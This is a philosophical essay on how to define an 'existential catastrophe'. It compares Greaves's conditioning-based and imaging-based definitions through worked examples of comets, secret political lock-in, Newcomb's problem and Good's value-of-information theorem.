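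Relativism and the cloud theory both have critics. Von Fintel and Gillies, in *CIA Leaks*, attack relativism partly with a case in which Alex tells Billy that some keys might be in a drawer. Billy looks, finds nothing and asks why she said that. Alex answers that she never said they were there, only that they might be. MacFarlane thinks this shows only that Alex was right to make the remark at the time. In his view, she should still give it up now. Knobe and Yalcin (2014) tested eavesdropping and retraction cases experimentally and found evidence against the idea that people tend to call a "might" claim true only if it fits their own information. This evidence undermines theories that predict such a tendency. Sackris (2014), in *It Might Not Be All That Cloudy*, argues that the cloud theory is unworkable.

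"Existential catastrophe" is a technical term, so people who use it can say whose evidence they mean. The insider and the citizen could then agree that the loss is 9% on the insider's evidence and 94% on the citizen's. They would still disagree about whether the regime is locked in, but not about what the term means. The drawback is that nobody could call something an existential catastrophe without saying whose evidence they were using.

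### When the evidence gives no single answer

So far each evaluator has had one set of probabilities. According to the uniqueness thesis, any body of evidence permits exactly one rational state of belief. Greaves notes that without this thesis, a claim that something is an existential catastrophe may be true on some permitted credences and false on others, which can leave its truth indeterminate.

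Suppose two analysts study the same files on the regime. One puts lock-in at 40% and the other at 60%, and neither has made a mistake. With the values used above, the loss is 37.5% for the first and about 56% for the second. At α = 50% they reach opposite verdicts, and if the evidence permits both probabilities, it doesn't single out either verdict as correct. At α = 90% they agree that the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe. Giving up uniqueness therefore makes only some verdicts indeterminate.

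A single analyst can have the same trouble if her evidence supports no exact number. Philosophers represent such imprecise credences with a set of probability distributions. If the probability of lock-in ranges from 40% to 60% across her set, the loss ranges from 37.5% to 56%. She could call an event clearly an existential catastrophe if it passes the test on every distribution in the set, and clearly not one if it fails on all of them. At α = 50% the takeover would be neither, since it passes on some distributions and fails on others.

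This matters mainly because the ranges may be very wide for the far future. Some unpredictable effects cause no difficulty. Greaves points out that helping someone across the road could lead, through a series of accidents, to a dictatorship a century later, but that not helping could equally do so. In 2016 she drew attention to a harder problem, now known as complex cluelessness, in which we have systematic reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no clear way to weigh them.

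*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) discusses a charity whose work reduces child mortality. Donations may also affect population size and, through it, technological progress, and these effects could matter much more than the direct ones. One response to this uncertainty is to adopt very imprecise credences. The essay instead defends precise but fragile credences, which are best guesses that further investigation could easily change. Someone with a fragile credence of 60% in lock-in would call the takeover an existential catastrophe at α = 50%, though a week in the archives might change her mind. Her answer is definite, but it could mislead anyone who doesn't know how little supports it.

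*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* examines the related objection that long-run effects may be so hard to predict that the expected value of our actions depends mainly on their near-term effects. Extinction and lock-in seem less vulnerable to this objection than most events because their effects persist. But the test for an existential catastrophe also depends on how good the future would otherwise have been, which is much harder to estimate.

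Suppose the evidence allows any estimate from −20 to 80 units for the value of humanity's future, compared with extinction. Human extinction would count as an existential catastrophe on every positive estimate but not on any negative one. Whether it is an existential catastrophe would then be indeterminate, even though nobody doubts what extinction would involve.

An even more basic difficulty is that some possible futures have never occurred to anyone. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes an entry for "something unforeseen," since it would be foolish to assume that we have thought of every serious danger. But a catch-all needs a value as well as a probability. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a formal model of how agents learn about causes, includes an agent who knows that she may discover something she can't now describe. She values an action a at

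ξ(a) × v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × the expected value of what she can foresee

Here ξ(a) is the weight she gives to unforeseeable outcomes, and v\* is her best guess at their value.

We can apply the same formula to the takeover, using the insider's figures. Suppose unforeseeable outcomes have a weight of 0.3 and the takeover changes neither this weight nor v\*. If v\* is 100, expected value falls from 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86 units to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 5 = 33.5, a loss of 61%. If v\* is 0, it falls from 56 units to 3.5, a loss of 94%. If v\* is −200, expected value is already −4 before the takeover, below the value of extinction, and the test no longer makes sense.

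Past surprises don't help much in choosing v\*, since they include both antibiotics and nuclear weapons. If the evidence allows any v\* between 0 and 100, then at α = 90% it is unclear whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe, even though it removes 52.5 units whatever v\* is.

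## Why learning bad news seems to count as a catastrophe

Choosing an evaluator settles whose probabilities count, but not how an event must change them to be an existential catastrophe. The simplest reading of "causes the loss of expected value" compares the expected value of the future before and after the event, using the evaluator's probabilities at each time. If the expected value has fallen by more than the threshold fraction, the event was an existential catastrophe.

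People ordinarily describe a loss as a drop in value. If a flood reduces a house's value from $400,000 to $100,000, the owner has lost $300,000. But the price would also drop if a surveyor discovered that the foundations had been sinking for years, and nobody would say that the surveyor had damaged the house. Similarly, the expected value an evaluator assigns to the future can fall because the future has got worse or because she has learned that it was already worse than she thought.

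### False alarms and missed catastrophes

In the comet example, expected value falls from 99 units on Monday to 5 on Tuesday, so the announcement counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. The result is even odder if the astronomers find a misplaced decimal point on Wednesday and the probability of early extinction returns to 1%. Humanity has then gone through an existential catastrophe on Tuesday and an existential eucatastrophe on Wednesday, although the comet's course did not change on either day.

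If the evaluator's actual credences are what count, an existential catastrophe doesn't even require a mistaken calculation. Greaves points out that a bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make someone massively more pessimistic about humanity's future. Expected value has then collapsed according to that person's credences, so the tingle was an existential catastrophe relative to them.

Using evidential probabilities solves the problem in the finger case, because a tingle is no evidence about the fate of humanity. The problem remains in the comet case, where using them at most moves the catastrophe from the day of the calculation to the few nights of routine observation that supplied the evidence.

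The reading also misses real catastrophes. Greaves's first example is extinction itself, which does not lower the evaluator's expected value because it kills the evaluator. Suppose an undetected comet kills everyone in an instant on Thursday. Expected value was 99 units on Wednesday, and by Friday nobody is left to assign a lower one. If people do see the comet coming, almost all of the fall in expected value happens on the day of the announcement. The last 5 units are lost when the attempt to deflect the comet fails, so the impact removes nothing. The reading therefore counts the announcement as an existential catastrophe but not the impact.

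Her other example is a lock-in that nobody detects. For the citizen in the Secret lock-in case, expected value fell by only about 9% on the day of the takeover. If no evidence of the lock-in ever reaches him, it may never fall further.

Imagining an observer who outlives humanity would solve the problem for extinction. To solve it for the dictatorship, the observer would have to know about the lock-in, and then the expected value would no longer be the citizen's own. Greaves concludes that if the probabilities are evidential, "brings about" can't refer to a change over time. Instead, she has the evaluator suppose that the event happens.

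### The exchange of 2015

A commenter in the LessWrong thread on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report raised this problem indirectly, complaining that the definition depends entirely on the word "value," which people interpret in very different ways. For Christians, the commenter said, an irrefutable discovery that the story of Jesus was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe.

The example was meant to show that people value different things, but one reply treated it as a case of changed belief. On this view, the Christians would have lost no value by discovering that there is no heaven, because there was none before the discovery either. They would only have reassessed how much value they could expect.

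Someone then objected that this answer needs a special meaning of "expected value" that includes only some kinds of uncertainty. It would have to depend on whether a comet is actually on course for Earth, but not on whether anybody knows about it. If it also depended on what people know, then going from a low probability of impact to near certainty would itself be a catastrophe, and people should avoid it.

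The response began "Kind-of?" and proposed that people assess past expected values using the information they have now, not just the information they had then, so that "finding out bad news isn't the catastrophe."

Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter made the same objection about any sharp drop in expected value that comes from learning how likely a disaster is. Another reader said this sounded like evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. By that argument, the reader said, you should keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. The first commenter agreed and said the trouble with the report was that it didn't distinguish such a drop from an actual catastrophe.

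Cotton-Barratt and Ord had ruled out this reading by choosing objective probabilities. One of them added in the thread that they had deliberately left value subjective, and that there might be interesting versions of the idea with subjective probabilities. Using objective probabilities removes the evaluator's own judgment of the probabilities from the definition. The proposal to reassess the past looks like a way of keeping that judgment.

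### Judging Monday by what people know on Tuesday

The proposal works well on the cases that prompted it. On Tuesday, people say that the future was worth only 5 units on Monday as well, although they didn't know it, so nothing was lost overnight. If they discover on Wednesday that a decimal point was misplaced, they say that the future was worth 99 units all along.

Taken literally, though, the proposal implies that no event counts as a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a takeover with a slight chance of escape, expected value fell from 80 units to 1. But after the takeover, people know that it happened. Given that knowledge, the future on Monday already included a dictatorship and was worth only 1 unit, so the takeover caused no loss of expected value. The same is true of every other event that people know about.

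The proposal therefore needs a restriction, which its author probably had in mind. People should use everything they now know about how matters stood on Monday, but nothing about what happened later. The reassessment then includes the comet, which was already on its way on Monday, but not the takeover, which happened on Tuesday. In some cases the restriction will be hard to apply. If the plotters had bribed every general by Monday night, it is hard to say whether the takeover had already begun.

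The thread contains a case where the restriction matters. Asked to name a past event that was nearly an existential catastrophe, one commenter offered Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago, and said that roughly 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived. (Researchers dispute how badly the eruption affected people.) Another commenter doubted, given the present world, that Toba had destroyed most of humanity's expected value. The reply was that extinction had some high probability P before and during the eruption, so a fraction P of expected value was lost at the time. The doubter accepted this as a fair point about how things looked from before the event. Toba destroyed very little expected value if the reassessment may use the fact that humanity survived, but it may have destroyed a great deal if the reassessment may use only what was settled during the eruption.

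Under the restriction, Monday's reassessed value is an estimate of Monday's objective chances, made with the best available information. One participant in the discussion disliked the talk of "objective probabilities", but the proposal needs something like them.

Present information is also incomplete, so a reassessment may not be the last. Imagine that a fire on Sunday destroys the only rocket capable of deflecting a comet. Nobody expects a comet, so the fire seems to reduce the expected value of the future very little. On Tuesday, astronomers announce a comet with a 95% chance of hitting the Earth. The rocket would have had a 90% chance of deflecting it. Based on Tuesday's information, the future was worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 100 = 90.5 units before the fire and 5 units after it. People now say that the fire was an existential catastrophe, with a loss of more than 94%. On Friday,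 better measurements show that the comet will miss, and the fire no longer counts as an existential catastrophe.

None of these judgments is foolish. People revise their views of past events all the time, and the citizen would do the same if the lock-in plans leaked. But they could never be sure that their judgment of the fire was final. The subjects of an undetected lock-in can reassess the takeover every year and still find a small loss, because they never learn of the lock-in. After extinction, nobody is left to reassess anything. The proposal therefore removes the false alarms but still misses these catastrophes.

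A reply to the proposal looked forward instead of back, from the position of someone deciding today whether to search for comets, before she has found one. When she considers a possible announcement, she should use her own present expectations about that case, which may differ from those of the people who will hear it. If her expectations match theirs, she agrees that they will be right, so the trouble will already have begun by the time they hear of it. Given that it has begun, finding out raises expected value.

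Suppose the comet is certain to hit unless someone deflects it, and the 5% chance of survival on Tuesday is the chance of deflecting it. The future is then worth 0 if nobody detects the comet and 5 units if someone does. So the announcement that lowered everyone's expected value by 94 units also made the future 5 units better than if the astronomers had missed the comet.

### What a rational person can expect from the news

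A rational evaluator may learn something terrible about existential risks, but she can't expect in advance that what she learns will be worse than what she already thinks. So she can't keep expected value high by staying ignorant, contrary to what the remark about not looking into these risks implies.

Imagine an astronomer who thinks there is a 10% chance that an unseen comet is on course to destroy humanity. The future is worth 0 units if there is such a comet and 100 if there isn't, so its expected value is 90. She can survey the sky, with a one in eight chance of an alarm that would raise the probability of an impact to 80%. Otherwise she gets an all-clear, which would lower it to zero. For now, assume that nobody can do anything about a comet.

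An alarm would cut expected value from 90 units to 20, a loss of 78%, and an all-clear would raise it to 100. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average (1/8) × 20 + (7/8) × 100 = 90 units, the same expected value she would keep if she cancelled the survey.

This is no accident of the numbers. Write f for a possible finding and P(doom | f) for the probability of doom once she has learned it. Then

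P(doom) = Σ P(f) × P(doom | f)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible findings. Each term on the right is the probability that she makes the finding and doom follows, and together these cover every way that doom can happen. The same holds for expected value, which today must equal the average of its possible values tomorrow. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

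The result depends on several assumptions. She must revise her probabilities by conditioning on what she learns, forget nothing and keep the same values. She must have given a probability to every finding she might make, so the result doesn't cover a survey that turns up a danger nobody had imagined. Looking for the danger must also leave it unchanged. A man whose finger tingles every November and makes him gloomy about the future isn't revising his probabilities by conditioning. He can predict in October that his expected value will fall, but that gives him no reason to think the future will be any worse.

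The average also uses her own present probabilities. Someone who has already seen the comet can predict that the survey will shock her. She can't predict this herself, because if she could, she should already have lowered her expected value.

A related result limits the chance of extremely bad news. If her probability of doom is now q, the chance that it ever reaches some higher level c is at most q/c, however long she keeps looking. For example, if she now puts doom at 10%, the chance that her estimate ever reaches 90% is at most 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. On the Monday before the comet announcement, people put early extinction at 1%, so they should have given at most about a one in 95 chance to that estimate ever reaching 95%.

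An example with 900 planets shows why. The inhabitants of each planet put their risk of doom at 10%, and their probabilities match how often doom really comes, so 90 planets are doomed. Among the planets where the probability reaches 90% at some point, nine in ten must be doomed, or that probability would have been too high. If 150 planets reached 90%, 135 of them would be doomed, but only 90 planets are. At most 100 planets, or one in nine, can therefore reach 90%.

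Let r be the chance that her probability of doom ever reaches c. When it first does, doom is at least c likely, so the total probability of doom is at least r × c. That total is q, so r can't exceed q/c. The argument uses only the first time her probability reaches c, so the number and timing of her observations don't matter. It needs the same assumptions as the averaging result, and they have to hold at every step. Doom that arrives without warning only makes r smaller, because in those cases her probability never reaches c.

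The bound also applies to the thresholds for an existential catastrophe. She would lose half of her 90 units only if her probability of doom reached 55%, and the chance of that ever happening is at most 0.1/0.55, or 18%. She would lose 90% of them only if it reached 91%, which has a chance of at most 11%. So when a rational person does receive news that bad, a real catastrophe is probably coming. But the bound limits only how often the before-and-after reading gives a false alarm. The comet announcement is consistent with the bound, and it still counts as an existential catastrophe on that reading, although it did no damage.

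### When information can change what people do

So far the survey has been useless, because nobody could act on it. Once people can act, they have a positive reason to look. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. If a stands for an action someone might take, his result is

Σ P(f) × max E(V | a, f) ≥ max Σ P(f) × E(V | a, f)

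where "max" means choosing the action that gives the highest figure. On the left, she looks first and picks the best action for each finding. On the right, she picks a single action in advance and sticks to it whatever the facts turn out to be. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has looked is still free to do what she would have done anyway.

Suppose the astronomer's government could build a comet defense that costs 5 units and has a 30% chance of stopping a comet. Without the survey, building it yields 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 − 5 = 88 units and not building it yields 90, so the government does nothing. With the survey, the government can wait for the result before deciding. After an all-clear it does nothing, and the future is worth 100. After an alarm, the chance of survival with the defense is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%, so building it yields 44 − 5 = 39 units, against 20 for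 doing nothing. The average over both results is (1/8) × 39 + (7/8) × 100, or about 92.4 units. The survey therefore raises expected value by about 2.4 units and cuts the probability of extinction from 10% to 7%.

Good's theorem assumes that the information is free, so that getting it uses up no money or time that people need for something else. It also assumes that the person who receives the information updates rationally and acts on what she has learned, and that the news has no effects except through her choice. An announcement that set off a panic and a nuclear war would break this last condition, as would a published recipe for a deadly virus. In those cases the publication does harm, and it would be reasonable to call it a catastrophe.

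### Avoiding the news to avoid the label

Someone who maximizes expected value will run the survey, but someone who minimizes the probability of existential catastrophe, as defined by the before-and-after reading, may not. The survey has a one in eight chance of producing an alarm, which would reduce expected value from about 92.4 units to 39. This is a loss of 58%, so at α = 50% the alarm counts as an existential catastrophe.

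Without the survey, the chance of an existential catastrophe on this definition is zero. The comet may still come, but it will kill everyone without warning, so nobody's estimate of expected value will fall. Anyone who followed Bostrom's Maxipok rule would therefore have to cancel the survey, even though cancelling it makes extinction more likely.

Even if the reading is patched so that extinction always counts, the government still gets a lower probability of existential catastrophe by skipping the survey. Without the survey, the probability is 10%, the chance that a comet kills everyone. With it, the probability is 12.5%, the chance of an alarm, because every alarm counts as a catastrophe and every extinction that still happens follows one. The probability rises even though the survey makes actual extinction less likely.

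The label "existential catastrophe" is wrong here, because the survey has done only good. An alarm is a sign that a comet is probably coming, and preventing the alarm does nothing about the comet. A rule to prevent existential catastrophes makes sense only if the term refers to events that make things worse.

Greaves says that even if discovering a secret lock-in counts as a catastrophe, this needn't lead anyone to misspend resources, because there is plausibly nothing people could do to make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. She cites work by the philosopher Bernhard Salow on whether people can deliberately design an inquiry to favor the conclusion they prefer.

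This is true of the survey, since canceling it gives up a seven in eight chance of an all-clear. That answer works for anyone who gives the all-clear its proper weight, but someone who only counts catastrophes gives it none. An all-clear raises expected value by less than 10%, which is too little to count as a eucatastrophe, and even a eucatastrophe would carry no weight under Maxipok.

Such a person could also tamper with the reporting. Suppose the astronomers publish only a vague warning, which they issue after every alarm and after one in seven of the all-clears. They then issue the warning with probability 1/4, and a comet is coming in 40% of those cases. Building the defense is still the right response, and it yields 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 − 5 = 67 units. The vague survey is worth (1/4) × 67 + (3/4) × 100 = 91.75 units, a little less than the full one, because the government sometimes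 builds a defense against a comet that the astronomers know isn't coming. But the warning lowers expected value by only 27%, too little to count as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. The probability of extinction is 7% with either survey, and a government that wanted to record fewer catastrophes would choose the vague one.

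## Supposing that the event happens: conditioning and imaging

The before-and-after reading goes wrong because it follows the evaluator's beliefs through time. Greaves instead holds the evaluator's evidence fixed at one moment and asks what the expected value of the future becomes on the supposition that the event happens. This works even if nobody notices the event. The evaluator can suppose that an undetected comet kills everyone, in which case expected value falls to the level of extinction, or that a regime takes over and is locked in without its subjects ever finding out.

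Supposing that the event happens also deals with the tingling finger case, even if expected value depends on actual credences. If a man supposes today that his finger will tingle, his estimate doesn't change unless he already thinks that tingles are a sign of doom.

There are two different ways to suppose something, however. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022) illustrate them with a classic example in *Four Approaches to Supposition*. Suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy. Then someone else did, because we know that somebody shot him. Now suppose instead that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy. Then Kennedy would presumably have left Dallas unharmed. In the first case, we treat the supposition as news about the actual world, which has to fit with everything else we know. In the second, we change one event and consider how history would have gone on from there. Conditioning is the standard mathematical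 model of the first, and imaging is one model of the second. Greaves bases a definition of existential catastrophe on each.

### Conditioning on the bad news

To condition on an event, the evaluator throws out every possible history in which it doesn't happen, then scales up the probabilities of the remaining histories until they add up to 1. On Greaves's definition 4.2, an event C is an existential catastrophe, relative to an evaluator and a time, if

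E[V, p] − E[V, p(· | C)] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p(· | X)])

This is the earlier test of how much is lost, using conditioning to find the expected value given C and given extinction (X). The evaluator's evidential probabilities at that time are p, and her probabilities after conditioning on C are p(· | C). V is the value of a whole history, and E[V, p] is the average of V weighted by p.

Greaves tests this definition on a later stage of Secret lock-in, when the dictatorship is in power but its subjects still hope to overthrow it. Let D be the event that humanity at large finds compelling evidence of the lock-in. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and D only reveals it.

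She gives no figures, so suppose that the future is worth 100 units if the regime isn't locked in, and 0 if it is or if humanity goes extinct. On humanity's evidence, the probability of lock-in is 10%, so the expected value is 90. If the lock-in is real, there is a 50% chance that documents proving it will surface. If it isn't, there is a 0.1% chance that equally convincing documents will surface, perhaps because somebody forges them.

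The probability of a real lock-in with documents is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, and the probability of documents without a lock-in is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.09%. Conditioning on D leaves only these two possibilities. The probability of lock-in rises to 5/5.09, or about 98.2%, and expected value falls by 98%, to about 1.8 units. The arrival of the documents is therefore an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

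For events like this, conditioning does no better than the before-and-after reading. If a rational evaluator conditions today on receiving some evidence, she gets the same probabilities she would have after receiving it.

The same problem arises for events that nobody would call news. Suppose the dictators send their palace guards home, which they would be very unlikely to do unless they knew that nobody could ever overthrow them. If the probabilities are the same as for the documents, sending the guards home is an existential catastrophe on definition 4.2, even though it helps the resistance, if anything. As Greaves observes, events that would be strong evidence of an existential catastrophe tend to count as existential catastrophes themselves.

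### Imaging on the bad news

With imaging, the evaluator takes each history in which no documents surface, asks how things would have gone if documents had surfaced, and moves the history's probability there instead of discarding it. Documents don't create a lock-in, so the 5% on the history with a lock-in and no documents moves to the history with a lock-in and documents. The 89.91% on the history with neither moves to one in which convincing documents surface even though the regime isn't locked in.

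| Possible history | Value | Original probability | Conditioned on documents | Imaged on documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in, documents surface | 0 | 5% | 98.2% | 10% |
| Lock-in, no documents | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| No lock-in, misleading documents surface | 100 | 0.09% | 1.8% | 90% |
| No lock-in, no documents | 100 | 89.91% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected value | | 90 | 1.8 | 90 |

Expected value stays at 90 units, so the arrival of the documents is no catastrophe. The evaluator uses the last column to work out whether the documents' surfacing would make the future any worse, and in the 90% of cases where the regime isn't locked in, documents wouldn't lock it in. The column makes misleading documents a thousand times more probable than she thinks they are, but she doesn't use it as a forecast, and she still believes that if documents do surface, the regime is almost certainly locked in.

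Greaves's definition 4.3 uses this operation. An event C is an existential catastrophe, relative to an evaluator and a time, if

E[V, p] − E[V, pᶜ] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, pˣ])

where pᶜ and pˣ are the evaluator's probabilities after imaging on C and on extinction. This is the version she prefers, with a further requirement that the loss be permanent.

Greaves first describes D as humanity's discovering that the lock-in has occurred, and later as humanity's discovering compelling evidence that it has. She needs the second description, because compelling evidence can mislead. Nobody can discover something false, so every history in which humanity discovers the lock-in contains a lock-in, and imaging on that discovery would raise the probability of lock-in to 1 and cut expected value to 0.

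The choice of operation also affects the baseline. Greaves conditions on extinction in definition 4.2 for consistency, but says that this is arguably misguided. To see why, suppose there is a 50% chance that technological civilizations usually survive and a 50% chance that they usually destroy themselves. Distant aliens' lives are worth 1,000 units in the first case and nothing in the second, where they die out early, so their expected value is 500 units. Suppose also that humanity's future is worth another 100.

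If human extinction would raise the probability of the gloomier hypothesis to 90%, conditioning on it lowers the expected value of the aliens' lives to 100 units. Extinction then seems to destroy 600 − 100 = 500 units, most of which belong to aliens it wouldn't affect. A takeover that wiped out 92 of humanity's 100 units would destroy only 18% as much. Imaging on extinction leaves the expected value of the aliens' lives unchanged, so extinction destroys only humanity's 100 units and the same takeover destroys 92% as much.

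### The general rule

The philosopher David Lewis introduced imaging in 1976. In his original version, each history in which the event doesn't happen gives all its probability to the single most similar history in which it does. Often there is no such single history, since a coin that nobody tossed might have landed either way. Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) and Peter Gärdenfors's *Imaging and conditionalization* (1982) therefore allow a history to divide its probability among several others. Leitgeb, in *Imaging all the People*, writes the general rule as

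pᶜ(w) = Σ p(w′) × T(w′, w)

The sum runs over all histories w′, and T(w′, w) is the share of the probability of w′ that moves to w when the evaluator supposes C. The shares from each history add up to 1, so the total probability stays the same. For Greaves, the share is the chance that w would come about if C happened, with things otherwise as they are in w′.

With these shares, imaging can account for the harm that news can do. Suppose that even without a lock-in, convincing documents would have a 60% chance of demoralizing the resistance so badly that the regime survived forever. Imaging then moves 60% of the probability of the history with no lock-in and no documents to a ruined future, and 40% to a good one. Expected value falls from about 90 units to 0.9 × 40 = 36, so the arrival of the documents is an existential catastrophe at α = 50%. That seems right, because in this case the documents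 would probably ruin a future that was still open.

Conditioning can be put in the same form, but the shares are the same for every history. In the example, conditioning divides the probability of each of the two histories without documents between real and misleading documents in the ratio of their original probabilities, 5 to 0.09. It therefore moves about 88 percentage points from histories without a lock-in to a history with one, although documents can't cause a lock-in.

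Lewis regarded both operations as minimal revisions, in different senses. Conditioning keeps the ratio between real and misleading documents at about 56 to 1, while imaging changes it to 1 to 9. But in a passage that Eva and colleagues quote, Lewis says that imaging involves "no gratuitous movement of probability from worlds to dissimilar worlds." Leitgeb connects the difference between the operations with a distinction from computer science between learning more about an unchanged world and learning that the world has changed. The documents give people more information about the same world, while the takeover changed it.

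### Newcomb's problem

The dispute between conditioning and imaging is familiar from decision theory, and Greaves borrows her remedy from there. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. You face a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed what you will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that you would take that box alone.

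Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Conditional on your taking one box, the million is almost certainly there, and you expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on your taking both, you expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. If you evaluate your options by conditioning on them, you should take one box.

But the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing you do now will change that. If q is your probability that the million is there, imaging on your taking one box gives an expected payoff of q × $1,000,000. Imaging on your taking both gives $1,000 more, so taking both is better whatever q is.

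Evidential decision theory uses the conditional figures, and causal decision theory uses figures like those from imaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as the difference between auspicious acts, which are signs of a good outcome, and efficacious ones, which help produce it. Taking one box is a sign that you are about to be rich, but it doesn't put the money in the box. Similarly, the documents are a sign of lock-in but do nothing to bring it about.

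Lewis objected that the noncausal theory recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. A government that asks its astronomers for vague comet warnings, so that it can record fewer catastrophes, follows much the same policy. Imaging avoids this problem by measuring an event's effects rather than what the event is evidence for.

### Reasoning back to causes

Imaging leaves expected value at 90 units only if the evaluator rules out backtracking counterfactuals when assessing each history. Greaves excludes these conditionals because they reason from an effect back to its likely cause. An example is the claim that if convincing documents surfaced, the regime would have to be locked in, because such documents would hardly exist otherwise. Accepting that claim would make expected value low again.

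In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) imagines that Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would gladly help.

Lewis thinks either conclusion can be correct in the right context, because counterfactuals are vague. Ordinarily, though, we keep the past as it was and imagine that Jim somehow overcame his pride. The phrase "would have to have been" often signals that someone has switched to the other reading. Greaves needs the ordinary reading, since only that one separates what an event would cause from what would have had to cause it.

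We can't keep all of the past fixed up to the last instant. Lewis imagines a match lying a foot away from the striking surface. If someone had struck it at noon, it would have needed time to cross that foot, so we have to allow a short transition beforehand. The documents need a transition too, because in a history without a lock-in someone has to produce them. The dictators might succeed if they forged them to crush the resistance, while an honest mistake by journalists might soon come to light. The evaluator has to consider how likely each route would be, because this affects how much harm the documents would do.

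A more serious difficulty arises when an event does great harm, but only because of a hidden cause that it also reveals. Greaves doesn't discuss such a case. Suppose that nobody has taken over the world yet, and there is a 10% chance that some faction secretly has the technology for permanent rule. With the technology, a takeover this year has a 20% chance of success, and the regime would last forever, making the future worth 0. Without it, a takeover has a 1% chance of success, and the regime would soon fall, leaving the future worth 100. If there is no takeover this year, the danger passes and the future is also worth 100.

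A permanent takeover has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so expected value is 98 units. A temporary one has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9%. If a takeover happens, the probability that it is permanent is 2/2.9, or 69%. Conditioning on a takeover reduces expected value to 31 units, a loss of 68%. Imaging leaves the probability of the secret technology at 10% and reduces expected value to only 90 units, a loss of about 8%. So on definition 4.3 a takeover isn't an existential catastrophe at either threshold, even though a takeover, if it happens, would probably ruin the future.

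One could answer that the real catastrophe is a takeover by a faction with the technology, and imaging on that narrower event does reduce expected value to 0. But people trying to prevent a takeover may be unable to tell whether the faction has the technology. They need to know how much good it does to prevent the takeovers that would actually happen, 69% of which would be permanent, but imaging averages mainly over histories in which no takeover would have happened.

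Combining the two operations gives more plausible results in both cases. The evaluator first conditions on the event, then uses imaging to ask how good the future would have been if the event hadn't happened. Given a takeover, the future is worth 31 units, and without the takeover it would have been worth 100. Given the documents, the future is worth 1.8 units, and it would have been worth the same without them, because the regime would have been just as likely to be locked in. The takeover is then a catastrophe at α = 50%, and the arrival of the documents isn't. This combination isn't part of Greaves's definitions, and it still requires counterfactuals.

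### When the evaluator is a group

Imaging has a further advantage if the evaluator is humanity as a whole. One simple way to get a group's probabilities is to average those of its members. Leitgeb explains a theorem of Gärdenfors's which implies that imaging the average gives the same result as imaging each member's probabilities and then averaging. Conditioning doesn't have this property in general, and Gärdenfors also proved that any method of revision that does is a form of imaging.

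If the members agree about values and about what would follow from an event in each history, and each finds that the event passes the test in definition 4.3, then it also passes on their average probabilities. Under definition 4.2, the group can reject a verdict that all its members share.

Suppose an optimist is sure technology will keep advancing. She thinks the future is worth 30 units if a world dictatorship arises and 100 if it doesn't, and she gives the dictatorship a probability of 40%. Her expected value is 72 units, and conditioning on the dictatorship reduces it by 58%. A pessimist is sure technology will stagnate. He thinks the future is worth 2 units with a dictatorship and 10 without, and he gives the dictatorship a probability of 1%. His expected value is about 9.9 units, and conditioning reduces it by 80%. At α = 50%, both call the dictatorship an existential catastrophe.

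Averaging their probabilities equally gives an expected value of about 41 units. Conditioning on the dictatorship reduces this only to about 29, a loss of 28%, so the group denies that the dictatorship is a catastrophe. The dictatorship does great harm on either view of technology, but it is also strong evidence that the optimist is right, which raises the expected value and offsets much of the loss. Imaging keeps the two views equally weighted, so the group's expected value falls to 16 units, a loss of 61%.

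### If you would take one box

Evidential decision theorists reject the usual moral of Newcomb's problem. They point out that people who take one box end up richer, and causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The philosopher Arif Ahmed offers a different kind of case in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now. Bet 1 pays $10 if P is true and costs $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and costs $10 if it is false.

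Bet 1 is better whether P is true or false, and Suzie can't change what happened yesterday, so Ahmed thinks causal decision theory recommends it. But Suzie believes that past causes determine what she does. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar. Ahmed concludes that she should take Bet 2 and that causal decision theory is wrong.

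Someone who agrees with him could adopt definition 4.2 and accept that the arrival of the documents is an existential catastrophe. Greaves considers this reasonable, since she thinks it needn't misdirect any resources. She prefers to call the documents evidence of a catastrophe, but offers this only as a preference, "for whatever it is worth."

Under definition 4.2, however, a follower of Maxipok would still cancel the comet survey to avoid an alarm. Conditioning on an alarm reduces expected value from about 92.4 units to 39, whereas imaging on it leaves the probability of a comet at 10%, so expected value is 88 units. This is the same as if the government built its defense without a survey. The loss is less than 5% and comes from the risk of building an unneeded defense. Under definition 4.3, a follower of Maxipok would run the survey, because it reduces the probability of a catastrophe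 from 10% to 7%.

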